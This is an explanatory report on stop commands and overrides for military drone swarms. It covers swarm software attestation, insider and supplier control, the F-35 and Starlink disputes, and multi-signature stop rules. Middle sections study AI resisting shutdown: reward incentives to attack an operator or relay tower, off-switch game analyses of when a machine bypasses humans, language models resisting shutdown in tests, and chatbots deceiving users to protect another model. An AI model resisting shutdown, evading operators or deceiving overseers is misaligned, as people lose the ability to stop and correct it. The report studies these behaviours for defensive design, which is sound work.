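The method has been slow to spread. DARPA chose HACMS in December 2023 as its most influential programme from ten years earlier, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, but Collins Aerospace (2025) was still reporting its initial integration of seL4 into its drone mission software.

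### Drones that check one another's software

A proof about a program doesn't help if the drone no longer runs that program. In remote attestation, a device shows which software it is running by sending a fingerprint of that software to a verifier, which compares it with the expected fingerprint. The device needs protected hardware to keep malicious software from forging the response.

Checking a large swarm one drone at a time is slow. In 2015, Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, in *SEDA*, proposed the first method for checking a whole swarm together, in which neighbours check each other:

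1. Before the mission, the operator gives each device its own signing key and a certificate with the fingerprint of its approved software. Neighbours exchange certificates and agree on a secret key for each pair.
2. The verifier sends a random number to one device, which starts the check. Each device passes the request on to its neighbours, so that the swarm forms a tree.
3. Each device checks the devices directly below it, and adds up how many in its branch passed and how many there are in total.
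4. The device at the top signs the totals and sends them to the verifier.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. Asokan and colleagues built two versions for small devices and simulated swarms of up to a million. *SEDAT* (2021) reports a time on the order of seconds for a million devices.

The tree makes this possible. If each device has at most two directly below it, seven levels are enough for 100 drones and 20 are enough for a million devices. If each level takes a tenth of a second, the check takes 0.7 seconds for 100 drones and two seconds for a million devices. Checking a million devices one at a time, at a tenth of a second each, would take almost 28 hours.

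An operator who learns only that 99 of 100 drones passed a check knows that something is wrong, but not which drone's key to withdraw. *ERASMUS* (2017) notes that the results of such checks can range from a yes or no for the whole swarm to the state of every device. More detailed results require longer messages. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) compares methods by the detail of their results, their accuracy and how closely the devices' reports match in time.

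Movement also makes checks harder. During a SEDA check, the swarm can move as a whole, but its network must keep the same layout. *PADS* (2018) proposes a method for swarms whose connections keep changing. With ERASMUS, devices measure themselves at intervals instead of waiting for a request, which can reveal malicious software that was present only between two checks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a protocol designed for changing drone swarms.

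A method called WISE saves messages by checking only some of the devices in each round. If one drone in a swarm of 100 is compromised and the verifier picks 20 at random, it has a 20% chance of checking the compromised one. After five independent rounds, the chance of having checked it at least once is 67%.

SEDA and most early methods assume that the enemy changes only software. A later protocol, confusingly named DARPA, also looks for physical capture. Each device regularly sends its neighbours a short signal, and they report the device if its signal stops for too long. This assumes that nobody can take a device apart without keeping it offline for some minimum time. The method may work in a factory, where a missing device is unusual, but jamming over a battlefield could make half the swarm look captured.

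For an override, a check of the drones' software is probably most useful just before launch, when the drones are on the ground and within radio range, their network is stable, and the operator can leave a suspicious drone behind. A check in flight can find a break-in that happened after launch, but not a false satellite position, because a false position doesn't change the software.

### What an enemy can still do

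Signing a stop command doesn't get it through jamming, so the drone still needs a safe response to a lost link. Signing also doesn't help against an enemy who has the operator's secret key, because his stop commands pass every check. The army can make the key harder to steal by keeping it in a chip that signs commands but never reveals the key. A thief would then have to take the chip or gain control of the operator's station, which the army might notice sooner than a copied key.

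Insiders are harder to guard against because they may already have access to the key. Requiring several people to give an order would limit what one insider could do. The last HACMS demonstration included a disloyal maintenance worker who loaded malicious software and a camera that came with malicious software installed. Neither could make the Little Bird leave its permitted area, because a protected program enforced the boundary. But that protection relied on sound hardware. If a supplier had tampered with the override's chip, the chip could pass every software check and still ignore a stop command. Using two override units from different suppliers would reduce this risk, but would add weight and more ways to cause a false stop.

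An enemy who captures a drone can work on it for months. Jonathan Zittrain proposed in Popular Science that a lock be measured by the time and effort needed to break it. By that measure, keys that expire quickly are worth the trouble of replacing them. If a good laboratory needs a week to extract a key and the army keeps the same keys for a year, the captor has up to 51 weeks to use them.

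## When the drone's own software works against the stop command

A drone can pass every check on its keys and software and still work against a stop command if its own army trained the software in a way that rewards it for avoiding stops. A swarm might then turn on its operator with no enemy involved. The best-known account of a drone doing this, given by a US Air Force officer in 2023, describes events that never took place.

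### Colonel Hamilton's story

Willison (2023) quotes the Royal Aeronautical Society's summary of a talk at its conference in Britain by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. Hamilton described a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. Training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred option. The AI then treated the human's refusals as interference with its mission and attacked the operator. According to Gizmodo, Hamilton added that the trainers penalized the system for killing the operator, so it started destroying the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

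On 2 June, Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said that no such testing had taken place and called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", as reported in Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). The Society added a note, quoted by PolitiFact, saying that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the thought experiment came from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not establish where it originated or verify which simulations the Air Force had run, but found no evidence that the incident had occurred.

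Hamilton also said that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that the outcome was plausible. The story illustrates how a badly chosen score can reward a system for attacking whoever stops it. But somebody made up the ending, so it can't show that a real system would behave this way, let alone how often. In a real simulation, the drone could have learned to attack its operator only if the programmers had let it destroy the operator and the tower and keep scoring afterwards.

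### Why a score for targets makes a stop costly

The story assumes reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earned more. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that such a system receives less reward if somebody ends a trial early.

Suppose a drone in training finds ten targets worth ten points each, and the operator refuses permission for four of them. The last column adds a penalty like the one in Hamilton's story.

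| What the drone does | Score if only targets count | Score with a 50-point penalty for harming the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 60 | 60 |
| Attacks the operator, then all ten targets | 100 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower, then all ten targets | 100 | 100 |

The penalty removes the program's incentive to attack the operator but not its incentive to attack the tower. The trainers could penalize attacks on the tower too, but they would have to think of every other way to escape a refusal before the program found one.

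Another remedy is to make the drone indifferent to being stopped. If it also earned ten points for every target the operator refused, it would score 100 by obeying and have nothing to gain from attacking the tower. The points have to match, because at 11 points per refusal the drone would score more by provoking refusals, for example by proposing absurd targets. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning programs, therefore calls for agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions.

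*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists three alternatives to indifference. Designers can keep the system from learning that anyone might stop it. They can make it prefer being off, but then it would shut itself down as soon as it could do damage, making it useless as a weapon. Or they can make it uncertain about what people want. *Enter the Matrix* proposes a variant of the first, which moves the interrupted program into a virtual world where it wrongly believes it is still collecting reward.

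*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that installing a kill switch is technically easy and that the hard part is training a system that does not learn to avoid it. It therefore calls Google's "big red button" a misleading newspaper description of the method for safe interruptions that Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong published in 2016. The paper extends the problem to groups of learning agents. In a swarm that trains together, a drone could also learn from its neighbours' stops. If drones that fly close to one particular member keep getting stopped, the others may learn to avoid that member, even though they have never been stopped themselves.

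### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the approach based on uncertainty. A machine aims to benefit a human but isn't sure what would do so. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose a drone has found a vehicle. With probability 0.6 it is an enemy rocket launcher, and attacking it is worth +10. With probability 0.4 it is a civilian lorry, and attacking it is worth −20. The three options are worth:

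- acting at once: 0.6 · 10 − 0.4 · 20 = −2
- switching off: 0
- letting an informed human decide: 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6

A machine that is unsure whether an attack is good does best by leaving its off switch alone, because the human will allow the attack only if it is good. A machine that is certain the attack is worth +10 gains nothing by asking, since it gets 10 either way. If the human wrongly blocks a good attack one time in ten, asking is worth only 9 on average, and the machine does better by bypassing the human.

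Wängberg and colleagues derive the value of asking for any belief and any error rate. In words, it is

P(good) · P(human allows it, if good) · gain − P(bad) · P(human allows it, if bad) · loss

For the drone in the example, this gives the following values.

| Machine's confidence that the attack is good | Act at once | Ask a human who never errs | Ask a human who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
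| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With the fallible human, the machine stops deferring at a confidence of about 95%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car is better able to decide what to do. But software can also be confident when it is wrong. A drone that reports 99% confidence about a lorry unlike any in its training data would ignore a human just when human judgement is most needed. Making the machine less confident in every case would not solve this, because a machine that is too uncertain about what people want is of little use.

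The game also includes no penalty for asking. At 90% confidence, asking the fallible human is worth only 0.9 points more than acting. If the operator can transmit only once a minute, as with Swarmer's system, the launcher may drive away in the meantime, and a delay that lowers the payoff by one point is enough to make acting without asking the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the human is the machine's only source of information about the goal in their game, and that a machine with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, learn more and decide alone.

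The main criticism is that the human may not have all the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a machine can have reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational human if each has information the other lacks. In the paper's example, a human wants to delete files and knows which version of the operating system is running, while the machine can detect whether the deletion code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely.

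| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the human can't see which code it has and does best by allowing the deletion only on the new system, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though the human and the machine have the same goal. A drone and its operator are in a similar position, since the drone has the camera view while the operator knows where friendly troops are. Giving the human better information doesn't reliably help, because Garber and colleagues found cases in which it makes the machine defer less.

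Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a machine might not value learning at all, or might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that a request to stop changes the situation, because it warns the machine that carrying on may be harmful. His example is his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the ground but drops it when told to. This reply applies to a machine that aims to do what people want, but not to a program that only counts destroyed targets.

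### Language models that resisted

The evidence that software resists shutdown comes from large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots. In the most comprehensive study, as Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that the next step would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to comply greatly changed how often they resisted.

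| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% resisted | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

(Thorstad gives the later figures only for Grok 4.)

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, the same research group, Palisade Research, put a language model in control of a robot dog and told it to patrol a room containing a red shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it took action to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour, but did not eliminate it in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate on the physical robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

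Researchers disagree about what these results mean. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers argue that unclear instructions explain them. They ran a similar maths test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight to the shutdown. At first it did so in 7% of runs. A warning that it must comply raised this to 84%. When the instructions also made clear that shutdown had priority and how to comply, the figure reached 100% over 1,000 runs. It stayed at 100% when the researchers told the model that they would wipe and replace it. The model also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had finished the task.

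Google DeepMind concludes that the test points to accidents caused by ambiguous orders more than to a drive to survive, though it doesn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. The models may also have suspected they were being tested. In a third of the runs in which Gemini did not comply at first, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. One reader objected in a comment on the post that the model had still identified shutdown as an obstacle to its task. The reader added that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a more capable system might find.

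Thorstad has further good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the maths test. It involved no serious harm, it is a single task, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model. But for an operator with an armed drone in the air, it matters little whether the software is trying to preserve itself or has misunderstood its orders, because the drone keeps flying either way.

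Models may also resist the shutdown of other models. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study by Potter and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model. Duke University's *I'm sorry HAL, I can't say that* (2026) suggests innocent explanations: the models may have absorbed human ideas of loyalty from training data, or may apply their training against causing harm too broadly. Either way, it would be unwise to let one drone's language model decide whether to pass on a stop command meant for another.

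### How far today's drones are from this

The drone software that armies are known to use in combat is much narrower than the language models in the tests, which could read a shutdown notice, work out what it meant for their task and choose among many responses. The target-recognition programs reported from Zaporizhzhia and the lock-on modules that Ukraine buys find a shape in a picture and calculate how to steer towards it. Such a program has normally finished learning before the flight, so it receives no reward in the air that a stop command could cut short. It also has no representation of an operator or a communication tower as an obstacle to its task.

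Ordinary faults can still cause a drone running narrow software to attack its own side or ignore an order to abort. Nothing published suggests that a drone in service has learned to work against its operator, but manufacturers rarely let outsiders examine their code.

The gap would narrow if an army used reinforcement learning to train a whole swarm, rewarding it for destroying targets. It would also narrow if an army let a language model assign the swarm's tasks, much as Palisade Research let one control its robot dog.

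### Keeping the stop out of the software's reach

A clear instruction to obey stop commands is useful but not enough for a swarm. If each of 100 drones resisted 2% of the time, independently of the others, all 100 would stop in only 13% of attempts. Even 1,000 tests without a failure, as with Gemini, are consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, all 100 drones would stop in 74% of attempts.

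The stop should therefore not depend on the software it is meant to stop. The separate stop hardware that protects against a frozen flight computer or an enemy's takeover also works here, as long as the drone's software cannot reprogram it or switch it off.

Expiring permission would remove the advantage of destroying the tower in Hamilton's story. If a separate timer grounds the drone a minute after the last renewal, destroying the tower ends the mission almost immediately. In the scoring example, the drone might hit one more target and finish with 10 points instead of the 60 it would get by obeying. Training under those conditions would favor keeping the link working. The timer would also ground a drone whose program had never learned to do so.

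Garber and colleagues cite research showing that a machine can have an incentive to tamper with what a human observes. This is another reason to check the drone's reports against a source its software does not control.

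## Who should be able to stop the swarm

An override gives its holder power over an army's weapons. The holder could be the unit that launched the swarm, its higher command, the state that supplied the drones, the company that built them or runs their network, or an international body. Any of them can send a stop command that has a valid signature but that the army using the drones would never have given.

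### Recipient, supplier or Security Council

In Scientific American, Jonathan Zittrain compared three possible holders of a kill switch. The simplest choice is the army or government that receives the weapons. With such a switch, Iraq could have disabled the tanks that ISIS captured in Mosul. Buyers would have little reason to object, since nobody else could switch off their weapons. But if a government falls, its successors may take over the switch along with the weapons.

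The supplying government could instead keep the switch, which Zittrain said would turn weaponry into "a service rather than a product". He expected many buyers to go elsewhere, though for some the United States might be the only willing seller. He noted that some American arms deals, including deals with Israel, already came with agreed limits, which a switch would enforce more strongly.

When Popular Science asked how an ally could be sure the switch wouldn't leave it vulnerable, Zittrain replied that allies may already lack that assurance. A supplier with a secret switch would presumably use it rarely, to keep its allies' trust. With a declared switch, the recipient at least knows the terms in advance, but it can't know how the supplier will interpret them during a war.

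Zittrain's most radical option was to let the United Nations Security Council trigger the switch by vote. He expected China or Russia to veto most attempts, but thought the Council might agree in cases like its arms embargo against al-Qaeda and ISIS. A vote would come far too late to stop a swarm in flight, so the Council could at most disable weapons that a group had captured and meant to keep.

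### The F-35 dispute

Europeans began to worry about kill switches controlled by suppliers in March 2025, after the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. Newspapers in several countries asked whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* reports the first denials. On 5 March Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said there was no indication that the jets could be disabled remotely. Two days later the Swiss defence department said that nobody could block its jets from outside and that it needed no consent to use them in its own defence. On 18 March the Pentagon's F-35 office said "There is no kill switch", according to *There Is No Kill Switch*, on the website of the jet's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

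No evidence of such a switch has emerged, but TWZ argues that the United States doesn't need one because it could stop supporting the jets. Before each mission, crews load files on enemy air defences, which the aircraft uses to find the route where it is hardest to detect. Facilities in the United States prepare these files. Many electronic parts are sealed, and the jets' owners have to send them away for repair. According to the analyst Bill Sweetman, the United States refused Britain's request for its own laboratory to reprogram the jets in 2009. Only Israel has negotiated the right to operate outside the American computer network, install its own software and do its own major maintenance, and it still needs parts from abroad.

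The United States has also shown that it will exclude a partner. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme, mainly for buying Russian air defence missiles, and blocked delivery of jets Turkey had already paid for.

The dispute may have cost the manufacturer some sales. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that two American allies had said publicly that they were reconsidering their fighter plans, and Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) described doubts in Canada and Europe. But the F-35 is hard to replace. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without it. Drones are easier to replace because many countries make them, so a drone supplier that insisted on holding the override would probably lose more sales than a fighter supplier would.

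A supplier can put pressure on an ally over weeks or months by withholding parts and data, but that can't stop a swarm in flight.

### Starlink in Ukraine

A network provider can act much faster. Ukraine guides many of its drones through Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and its military version, Starshield. Russia also used Starlink, despite American sanctions. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that Russian forces began guiding drones with it on a large scale in December 2025. On 26 January 2026, one of these drones circled over Kyiv for several hours.

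Ukraine responded with a whitelist, which it compiles and SpaceX enforces. Since 2 February, only listed Starlink terminals have worked in Ukraine. By 5 February Russian terminals were failing along the front, as Russian bloggers confirmed. Ukrainian officers disagreed about the effect. One said in the Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* that Russian assaults had slowed but not stopped, while another saw no difference. The whitelist also cut off some Ukrainians. One officer said that two of her combat positions lost communications (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*).

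In October, Ukrainian drone operators suddenly lost their connections to SpaceX's network in flight, and an adviser to Ukraine's president said the restrictions had come without warning and ruined a number of missions, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). The week before, the United States had reportedly threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless Ukraine ended its strikes on Russian oil refineries.

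The connection now failed above about 160 kilometres an hour, so fast interceptor drones could not use it, though soldiers in a trench still could. In a letter to Musk, senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) date these restrictions to 13–24 October and say that Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks in that period. They don't estimate how many of those attacks Ukraine could have stopped without the restrictions. They also cite a Reuters investigation that found Musk had ordered an earlier shutdown while Ukraine was retaking territory from Russia.

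According to WKYU's *Musk says SpaceX did restrict Starlink* (2026), Musk said that SpaceX had restricted Starlink because Ukraine broke its terms of service by using it for offensive strikes, but that the US government decided on any limits to Starshield. When asked who had ordered the restrictions, President Trump said, "I wouldn't tell you if I did know." Business Standard's *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed curbs after Ukraine service restored* reports that his secretaries of state and defence denied that the administration was involved, while his vice president hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk.

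Anonymous sources also disagree. One told CNN that SpaceX executives and defence officials had privately blamed the White House, but other officials said Musk had acted alone, according to Hindustan Times' *Top Democrat lawmaker threatens to block SpaceX's federal funding*.

New restrictions followed in November. SpaceX denied imposing any and blamed technical problems, according to UNIAN's *Democrats in Congress are threatening to cut off funding for SpaceX*. But by late November, service was normal in areas Ukraine held and still limited over occupied territory, according to UA.News' *Zelenskyy said there have been positive signals from the U.S. regarding Starshield*. A technical fault would be unlikely to follow the front line so closely. Zelensky said each side blamed the other: "Technically, it's SpaceX. Politically—I don't know."

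Congress has not established who made the decision either. Representative Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, threatened to withhold money from systems that the government doesn't fully control. *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026) reports that no such limits were in force by 21 November. ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád* reports that Ukraine has tested its own guidance system and is developing satellites.

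Any company that carries a swarm's messages has some control over stopping the swarm, even if nobody gave it that role. It can block a signed stop command but can't forge one. If the drones' permission to fly expires unless renewed, the company can also ground them by blocking the renewals. An army that uses an outside network therefore needs a second path, such as its own radios, for both stop commands and renewals.

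The dispute also shows why an override should record who used it. If each holder signs orders with their own key and the army keeps a copy of each order, the army can at least find out whose key stopped its drones.

### Comparing the holders

| Holder | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit in the field | It sees the drones' behaviour first and can act within seconds | The enemy may overrun it, and it may be reluctant to give up its own attack |
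| Higher command | It knows about ceasefires and the positions of other units | It is further away and may hear of a fault too late |
| Supplying state | It can act if the recipient misuses the drones or loses them | It can use the override to put pressure on the recipient |
| Manufacturer or network provider | It may be the first to find a flaw that all the drones share | One employee or one break-in could affect every customer |
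| International body | No single state controls it | Vetoes and slow decisions |

For a swarm in flight, the unit and its command are the best choices to control the kill switch because they can act in time and suffer directly from a false stop. A supplier has a stronger case for controlling a lock on stored weapons, where speed matters less. To limit the supplier's leverage, the lock could require orders from both the supplier and the recipient. This would protect against thieves, but not against a recipient who misuses the drones.

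A manufacturer that finds a dangerous flaw can warn the army and leave the decision to it.

### What an insider could do

A holder of the kill switch who works for the enemy could disarm his own side by stopping the swarm just as an attack begins. He could also keep the swarm flying against orders by refusing to send a stop command or by continuing to renew the drones' permission to fly.

Making it harder for a disloyal person to keep the swarm flying makes it easier for one to stop it wrongly, and vice versa. If five people can each stop the swarm alone, one disloyal person among them can't keep it flying, because any of the other four can stop it. But any one of the five can also disarm the army by stopping the swarm. If each has a 5% chance of being disloyal, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%.

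An insider may not need a key if he can influence who receives permission. Thubron's *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff* reports that after the Starlink whitelist came into force, Russian forces advertised for civilians inside Ukraine who would register terminals in their own names. Khimich's article says that a Russian agent registered more than 1,000 terminals. Even if SpaceX enforced the list perfectly, it could still connect those terminals because they were on it. A swarm's list of approved members has the same weakness if one person can add drones to it unchecked.

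### Coups

The most serious misuse of a swarm would be against the army's own country. People who plan a coup normally need soldiers to take part, and soldiers can refuse. In August 1991, special forces in Moscow did not carry out a plan to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If one operator can direct a hundred drones, plotters need to win over far fewer people. An override could also help the plotters, because whoever controls it can ground the drones of units that stay loyal.

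A country can divide the authority over a swarm. For example, the swarm could be allowed to fly over home territory only while three out of five people, in separate institutions, keep renewing its permission. Plotters would then need three of these people instead of one commander. Several institutions could also each hold the power to stop the swarm, so that plotters would have to control or cut off all of them.

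This makes a coup harder but doesn't rule it out. A president who appoints all five keyholders may choose loyal friends, and plotters can arrest a keyholder or threaten his family. With enough time, they can also remove the override from drones they already hold. Armies will want an exception to the rule for emergencies, and people who seize power often claim that there is an emergency.

Dividing the authority to stop the swarm protects best if the keyholders owe their jobs to different people and nobody can replace them quickly. The country would also be safer if some of its forces didn't depend on drones that the same override can stop.

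### A three-of-five rule

To require several people for a stop, the army can give five holders a secret key each and store the five matching public keys on every drone. The drone then obeys a stop command only if it carries valid signatures from at least three of them. If each holder is reachable with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are reachable is

10 · p³ · (1 − p)² + 5 · p⁴ · (1 − p) + p⁵

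The three terms cover exactly three, exactly four and all five holders. With p = 0.9 the sum is 99.1%, compared with 90% for a single holder. The same formula gives the chance of a corrupt majority. If each holder is corrupt with probability 0.05, at least three are corrupt only 0.12% of the time, compared with 5% for a single holder. Other rules give these results:

| Signatures required | The holders can order a stop | Corrupt holders can order one by themselves |
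|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three of five holders to agree makes abuse less likely than with a single holder, and also makes it more likely that a stop can be ordered. Requiring all five would almost rule out abuse, but the holders could then order a stop only 59% of the time.

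Corrupt holders can also refuse to sign when a stop is necessary. If each holder is both reachable and honest 85.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.95), three honest signatures are available 97.6% of the time, compared with 85.5% for a single holder.

Requiring three of the five holders to sign slows the decision. Suppose they need 20, 30, 60, 120 and 300 seconds to answer the call, understand the situation and sign. The order is complete when the third signature arrives, after 60 seconds, so the two slowest holders don't delay it. An operator who is watching the swarm might decide in two seconds.

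The calculation also assumes that the holders fail independently, and in a war they often won't. If all five rely on one network, a single attack can cut them all off. Suppose each is still unreachable 10% of the time, but half of that time is because the shared network is down. The rule then works only 94.9% of the time instead of 99.1%.

Shared causes of corruption increase the risk even more. If half of each holder's 5% risk comes from something that corrupts all five together, such as loyalty to the same faction, the chance of a corrupt majority rises from 0.12% to about 2.5%, more than 20 times as high. Five officers on one general's staff may therefore protect the army little better than one officer. Holders with different locations, communications and superiors protect it better, though they will probably take longer to agree.

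### One to stop, several to resume

An army can avoid most of the delay by letting one person stop the swarm and requiring three of five holders only for the less urgent order to resume. Suppose the operator and one commander can each order a stop alone. With the same probabilities as before, at least one of them is reachable 99% of the time, and neither has to wait for the other. The chance that at least one is corrupt is 9.75%, far higher than under a three-of-five rule. But a corrupt holder acting alone can only stop the drones, and the chance that enough holders are corrupt to restart them is 0.12%.

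Whether one person should be able to stop the swarm alone depends on the kind of stop. If the drones circle or fly home (a soft kill), a false stop interrupts the mission, but the other people who hold the stop control may be able to send the drones back to work. If the stop cuts the motors (a hard kill), nobody can undo it. One person should therefore be able to order a soft kill of the whole swarm or a hard kill of a single drone, while a hard kill of the whole swarm could require two people. The exception would be a swarm heading for people nearby, who could die while the operator waits for a second person. An army that needs the operator to act alone in such cases has to accept that a corrupt operator could destroy the swarm.

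Deciding who can stop a swarm is harder when it protects troops, because even a short pause can expose them. The army could require two people for a soft kill of the whole swarm as well, and let the operator stop drones only one at a time. The response to a fault that affects every drone would then be slower.

A corrupt holder could also stop the swarm again each time the others resume it. Three of the five holders should therefore be able to suspend any holder's right to stop it. But a corrupt group of three could use this power to suspend the honest holders and keep the swarm flying. Ending every suspension when the drones land would limit this abuse, as long as the drones have to land for fuel or fresh batteries.

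## What military rules and treaty talks require

No treaty in force requires an army to be able to stop a drone in flight. The old treaty rules for mines and torpedoes don't cover drones. The closest general duty is in Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires soldiers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. People who can still stop an attack must then do so, but they don't have to choose a weapon that can be stopped. Artillery shells, for example, are lawful even though nobody can call them back. More specific demands come from national policies, a political declaration and the draft texts of talks in Geneva.

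### The Pentagon's directive

The United States has the most detailed public policy, Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has activated them, as well as some that leave the choice of target to a person. Several of its requirements bear on an override:

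- The weapon has to complete its attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator.
- If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.
- Its hardware and software need protection against tampering and cyberattack, in proportion to the harm that interference could cause.
- Trained operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

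A drone with no radio link can follow the rule on breaking off. Suppose a commander gives a swarm 30 minutes to attack vehicles in an area of five by five kilometres. A drone that has attacked nothing by then must contact the operator or break off, and if jamming prevents contact, it must break off. But a drone that attacks a civilian lorry inside the area in the tenth minute is within both limits. The directive also sets no maximum time or area, so a commander could let the swarm search a whole province for ten hours. A drone that breaks off is still in the air, so somebody has to decide where it comes down.

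The directive is stricter about weapons it calls operator-supervised. The operator must be able to intervene and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, even when the weapon has failed. This is close to a full definition of an override, but an army doesn't have to put its weapons in this class. Weapons without supervision normally need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before use. Supervised weapons can skip that review only for certain purposes, such as defending a base or a ship against a sudden attack, so an attack swarm would normally need the review even with a perfect override. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

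The directive defines failure broadly, to include jamming, spoofing, enemy cyberattacks and supply-chain tampering as well as ordinary software errors. Designers have to minimise the probability and consequences of such failures, but the directive sets no maximum probability.

The directive also excludes mines, unarmed platforms and munitions that an operator guides remotely, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Excluding unarmed scouts makes sense, since a runaway scout does little harm. But the exclusion of remotely guided munitions means the directive's tampering rule doesn't cover a one-way attack drone that a pilot steers all the way, even though an enemy could try to take it over with forged orders.

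Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, said it set requirements and did not prohibit developing any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, called that version an inadequate response to the risks.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged clearer definitions. The deadline was 3 September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the published one. Yearly reviews could help an override keep up with new methods of attack, but they could also make it easier to drop a requirement that slows down a purchase.

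### Deactivation as a principle

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence. The last is that AI should be "governable", which includes "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The 2023 directive applies these principles to weapons that use AI.

The principle requires a capability, which is stronger than a promise to try, but the word "unintended" weakens it. If a drone is working as its designers intended when a ceasefire begins or a school bus stops beside the target, the principle doesn't clearly require that anyone be able to stop it. An operator should be able to override a swarm for any reason.

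The principle also leaves open whether a person or a machine does the deactivating. The advisory board's 2019 draft referred to "human or automated" disengagement, but the Pentagon left those words out. A timer that grounds a drone when its permission expires would probably satisfy either version.

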